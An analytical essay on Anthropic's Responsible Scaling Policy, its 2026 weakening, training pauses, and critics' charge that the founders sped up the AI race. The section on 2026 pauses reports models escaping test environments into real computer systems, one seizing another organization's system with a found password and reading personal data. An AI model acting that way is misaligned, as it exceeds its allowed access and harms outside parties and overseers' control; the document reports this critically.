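Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their abilities were. Each higher level required stricter protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause until the safeguards caught up. This was a serious promise for a company that sold models, because in that situation safety would come before revenue, whatever competitors were doing.

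Christiano praised such policies that autumn, partly because they made a pause more likely if a company could not put its protections in place quickly enough, but he did not think they could replace regulation. Siméon Campos, a critic with an interest in risk management, thought Anthropic had ignored established methods and that its framework allowed "overselling while underdelivering".

Anthropic soon began loosening the details of its safety policy. In 2023 it had promised to define the fourth safety level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it treated Claude Opus 4 as level three without having published a definition of level four. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

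In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor said the purpose was to avoid slowing development. The case for the change is that a pause by one careful company achieves little if less careful ones continue, and may let them take the lead.

This argument is reasonable, but it was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway. The new condition, which Transformer covered in an article titled "The end of voluntary pauses", also removes the pledge where it would have mattered most. Anthropic's policy no longer requires it to stop when it is level with its rivals, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. A company with a comfortable lead has room to pause and might do so without a policy.

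### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic nevertheless paused some of its work in 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that it delayed training a new flagship model for more than a month while it strengthened protection against theft. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks. Four of its models had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A testing error had left the environment connected to the internet. One model, working on a task it could not complete, found a stored password, used it to take control of another organization's system, and read someone's personal data.

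These pauses are decent evidence that Anthropic's managers will give up some speed, and the company told investors that future ones could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. But the longest pause protected Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, which a company interested only in profit would also want to do, and the others followed tests that had already gone wrong. Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor whose surveys had tested GPT-2's news articles, said that the real test of Anthropic's commitment would come when the public benefit became costly.

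On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But Mowshowitz had thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in its prospectus. He had also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei's statement was stronger than the policy Anthropic had adopted in February.

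### Did the founders speed up the race?

Some critics in the AI safety movement argue that the founders did much to start the race they warn about, first by building GPT-2 and GPT-3 and then by founding a rival company. These critics think it hardly matters whether the founders disliked OpenAI's commercial turn, because the founders had made it possible.

Much of the evidence comes from Hao, who writes that in April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2, and persuaded him just enough for Microsoft's investment to go ahead. Microsoft was to supply a machine with 10,000 of the best chips for training neural networks, at a time when people considered a few dozen a lot. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3. Some colleagues thought scaling up gradually would be more measured and predictable, but Amodei refused to compromise, and Altman,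 Brockman and Sutskever supported him.

In January 2020 Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown, four of the seven future founders, helped write a paper on scaling laws. These are formulas that relate a language model's performance to its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. A competitor could use them to estimate how much a larger budget would improve a model. Critics ask why people who wanted more time for safety research would publish these formulas.

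The founders' group expected that another laboratory would soon have done the same work if they had not. Google is the main test of this claim, since its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, who led Google's research, urged his division to pool its computing for one giant model, but the company's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Hao concludes that no other company or investor was putting comparable sums into scaling before ChatGPT. But GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and several groups had copied GPT-2 within months. The founders probably hastened a race that would have happened anyway, though nobody can say by how many years.

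Christiano has described another defense that was common at OpenAI, based on "hardware overhang". If developers hold back while chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, whoever eventually scales up can do it in one enormous jump, leaving society little time to adapt. Scaling early spreads the same progress over more years. Christiano thinks the effect was real, and worth more than the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Critics answer that scaling also increases the supply of chips, since Microsoft built more data centers for OpenAI and Nvidia made more chips to fill them. This objection seems strong, because the overhang argument assumes that hardware would have arrived at much the same pace even if nobody had bought it for AI.

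The founders bear less responsibility for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released almost two years after they left. But ChatGPT did rely on the feedback method that Christiano, Amodei and others developed.

The second part of the charge concerns Anthropic itself. Hao quotes one of those who left as saying "we're on a clock", because the scaling laws implied that leading models would keep getting more expensive to build. If so, they hurried to leave while they could still afford to compete. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up AI progress. That July it released a version of Claude that could read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT could, and in October 2024 it released a model that could operate a computer. Its chief product officer, Mike Krieger, told Kahn that it builds specialized products only if they help with some hard problem in general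 intelligence or speed up progress toward superhuman AI. Claude Code, its programming tool, met the second condition because it might help write future models. By October 2026, on Mowshowitz's reading, the company's central business plan was for AI to improve itself, and it was warning investors that it would lose to its rivals if that plan failed.

### The founders' reply

Anthropic says a safety-focused company can influence the others only if it competes with them. It argued in 2023 that serious safety research needs the most advanced models, which are expensive, and that commercial success helps pay for them. It also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its safety practices to keep customers and staff, and said this required it to be technically and commercially viable.

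OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied Anthropic's scaling policy, at least in form, soon after it was published, though the British government had also asked leading companies to describe their policies before its AI safety summit. A research group without a competitive model probably would not have had this influence. But Anthropic has since weakened the policy it was encouraging others to adopt. It also opposed California's 2024 safety bill, SB 1047, partly because the state could have penalized companies before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support, and the governor vetoed it.

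In his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. According to Moran, he wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company whatever its competitors did, but according to Mowshowitz, it wanted the other proposals to apply to all companies.

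OpenAI had made much the same argument for itself in its Charter, which Amodei helped write. At Anthropic, he kept the Charter's reasoning about working at the frontier, but under different leadership.
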